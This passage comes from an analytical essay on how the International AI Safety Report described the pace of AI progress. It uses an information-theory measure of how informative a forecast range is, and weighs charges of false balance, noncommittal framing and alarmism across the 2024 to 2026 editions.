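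Bengio and colleagues were more precise when they had measurements. They report that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and that the underlying studies are consistent with anything from two to six times. This range is also wide, but it has content because a careful study that found a figure of 1.2 or 10 would contradict it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the efficiency range describes past data and the range of paces describes the future.

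Information theory offers a rough way to measure the difference. If a statement rules out outcomes to which the reader had given a total probability of *e*, it conveys

−log₂(1 − *e*) bits,

where one bit is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose an official gave a 1% chance to AI getting worse. A range that rules out only this conveys about 0.014 bits. If the official also thought a complete stall had a 25% chance, a credible statement ruling out a stall would convey about 0.42 bits, nearly 30 times as much.

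This calculation supports the second premise but also shows a flaw in the first, which considers only what the range excludes. A range can also help by including an outcome the reader had dismissed. In the earlier example of a government choosing between acting early and waiting, acting early was better if fast progress had more than a 4% chance. An official who had put the chance at 1%, then read that some experts consider such progress likely, might raise the estimate to 5% and decide to act early. The range would also help an official who had planned for continued growth and never considered a stall.

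This is the best defence of a wide range, but it only works for readers who were too sure of one future. An official who already took every pace of progress seriously would learn almost nothing from the range and would need probabilities.

The lack of an agreed forecasting method is a weaker defence, since it didn't prevent the writers from publishing individual experts' estimates. The Chair's note in the January 2025 edition is a stronger one. It discussed only a pace that stays high or accelerates, which gave readers of the whole volume a hint about direction that the key finding lacked. But that hint is easy to miss in a signed note, and it gave no odds.

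### Was it false balance?

False balance means presenting views as similarly well supported when they aren't. For example, a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that the climate is warming gives viewers the impression that researchers are evenly split. The International AI Safety Report's range of possible paces of AI progress is false balance only if the report presented those paces as similarly well supported and the evidence available at the time clearly favoured some of them.

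AI has advanced very quickly since 2024, which makes the people who expected a short-term slowdown look wrong now, but it doesn't show that their view was poorly supported when the International AI Safety Report described it. Someone who says that a die will probably not land on six has judged the evidence correctly, even if it then lands on six.

The charge that the May 2024 interim report was too noncommittal is unproven. The report cited strong trends on one side and real doubts about reasoning, data and energy on the other. The large survey that AI Impacts had released a few months earlier asked when AI would reach distant milestones, not how quickly it would improve over the next few years. Nobody seems to have had a count of experts, or a method of weighing the evidence, that would have shown one view of the pace to be clearly better supported.

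The charge of false balance is a little stronger against the January 2025 report, because the o3 results had arrived and pointed towards faster progress. But they came after the cut-off date for evidence, and Bengio reported them prominently. A critic could also have made the opposite charge. Most respondents to the AAAI survey published two months later doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. If that was already the majority view in January, the report's even-handed account of the scaling debate may have given the optimists too much weight. Anyone who alleges false balance has to say which side benefited, and the test results and the survey support different answers.

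The February 2026 edition is most open to the objection that it was too noncommittal in its treatment of a stall. By then, Bengio and colleagues had written in Transformer that further improvement was more likely than a plateau. The experts interviewed for the OECD paper had mostly described slower or continued progress, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the time horizon that the OECD projected for a stall. Yet the edition lists the stall first among its four scenarios and gives it about as much space as the others, with no indication that it was less likely.

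The International AI Safety Report never called the scenarios equally likely, and its executive summary says that trends are consistent with continued improvement. An estimate for a single model is also uncertain, and AI could have stalled at a higher level than the OECD described. These points only partly answer the objection, because the evidence at the time favoured some further improvement over a complete stall, and the report could have said so in one sentence beside the scenarios.

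The charge of being too noncommittal is much weaker when applied to the report's decision not to rank slower, continued and accelerated progress, which was defensible given the evidence. LEAP's first results put moderate progress ahead of slow and rapid progress, but its organisers had just had to correct what the percentages in those results meant. The trends in compute and time horizons could not show whether the next five years would match the last five.

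### Can both objections be right?

A text can draw both objections at once, because alarmism concerns what it leads readers to imagine, while being noncommittal concerns what it asserts. For example, a forecast that tomorrow could bring anything from still air to a hurricane would frighten many listeners, but it would almost never be wrong because it rules out so little.

In 2024, The Logic summarized the interim report as concluding that the field is moving very fast but that its direction is unclear. A reader can find that summary both worrying and uninformative.

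The objection that the report was too noncommittal fits the first two editions better than the objection that it was too alarmist. Those editions made few firm claims about the overall pace of progress, and they gave a slowdown at least as much emphasis as very fast progress. Both objections are somewhat stronger against the 2026 edition. Its scenarios are vivid, and AI systems that work as well as human employees are easier to remember than systems that resemble those of 2025. The edition gives no probabilities for these scenarios, so readers cannot tell from the description how seriously to take them.

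In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said that the pace of advances was "still much greater than" the pace of progress in managing the risks. He said that he was speaking as a researcher and not as Chair in parts of the interview, but few readers are likely to remember the distinction. Someone who read both the interview and the report might find the interview alarmist and the report noncommittal.

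Seoighe and Knott also both worried about the report's influence, but for opposite reasons. Seoighe feared that a bleak tone would weaken the interim report's effect on policymakers. Knott noted that the Paris summit had not used the next edition, and suggested the lack of concrete advice might be one reason. Neither had evidence about what policymakers thought, and the change of government in Washington may have mattered more than anything in the text.

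Giving probabilities for its scenarios would go some way towards meeting both objections to the report, at least on pace. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress an average chance of 14%. A figure like that is a definite estimate, and it also shows that the most dramatic scenario is considered unlikely. It would reassure an official who had thought extremely rapid progress as likely as not, while giving one who had dismissed the idea more reason to worry.
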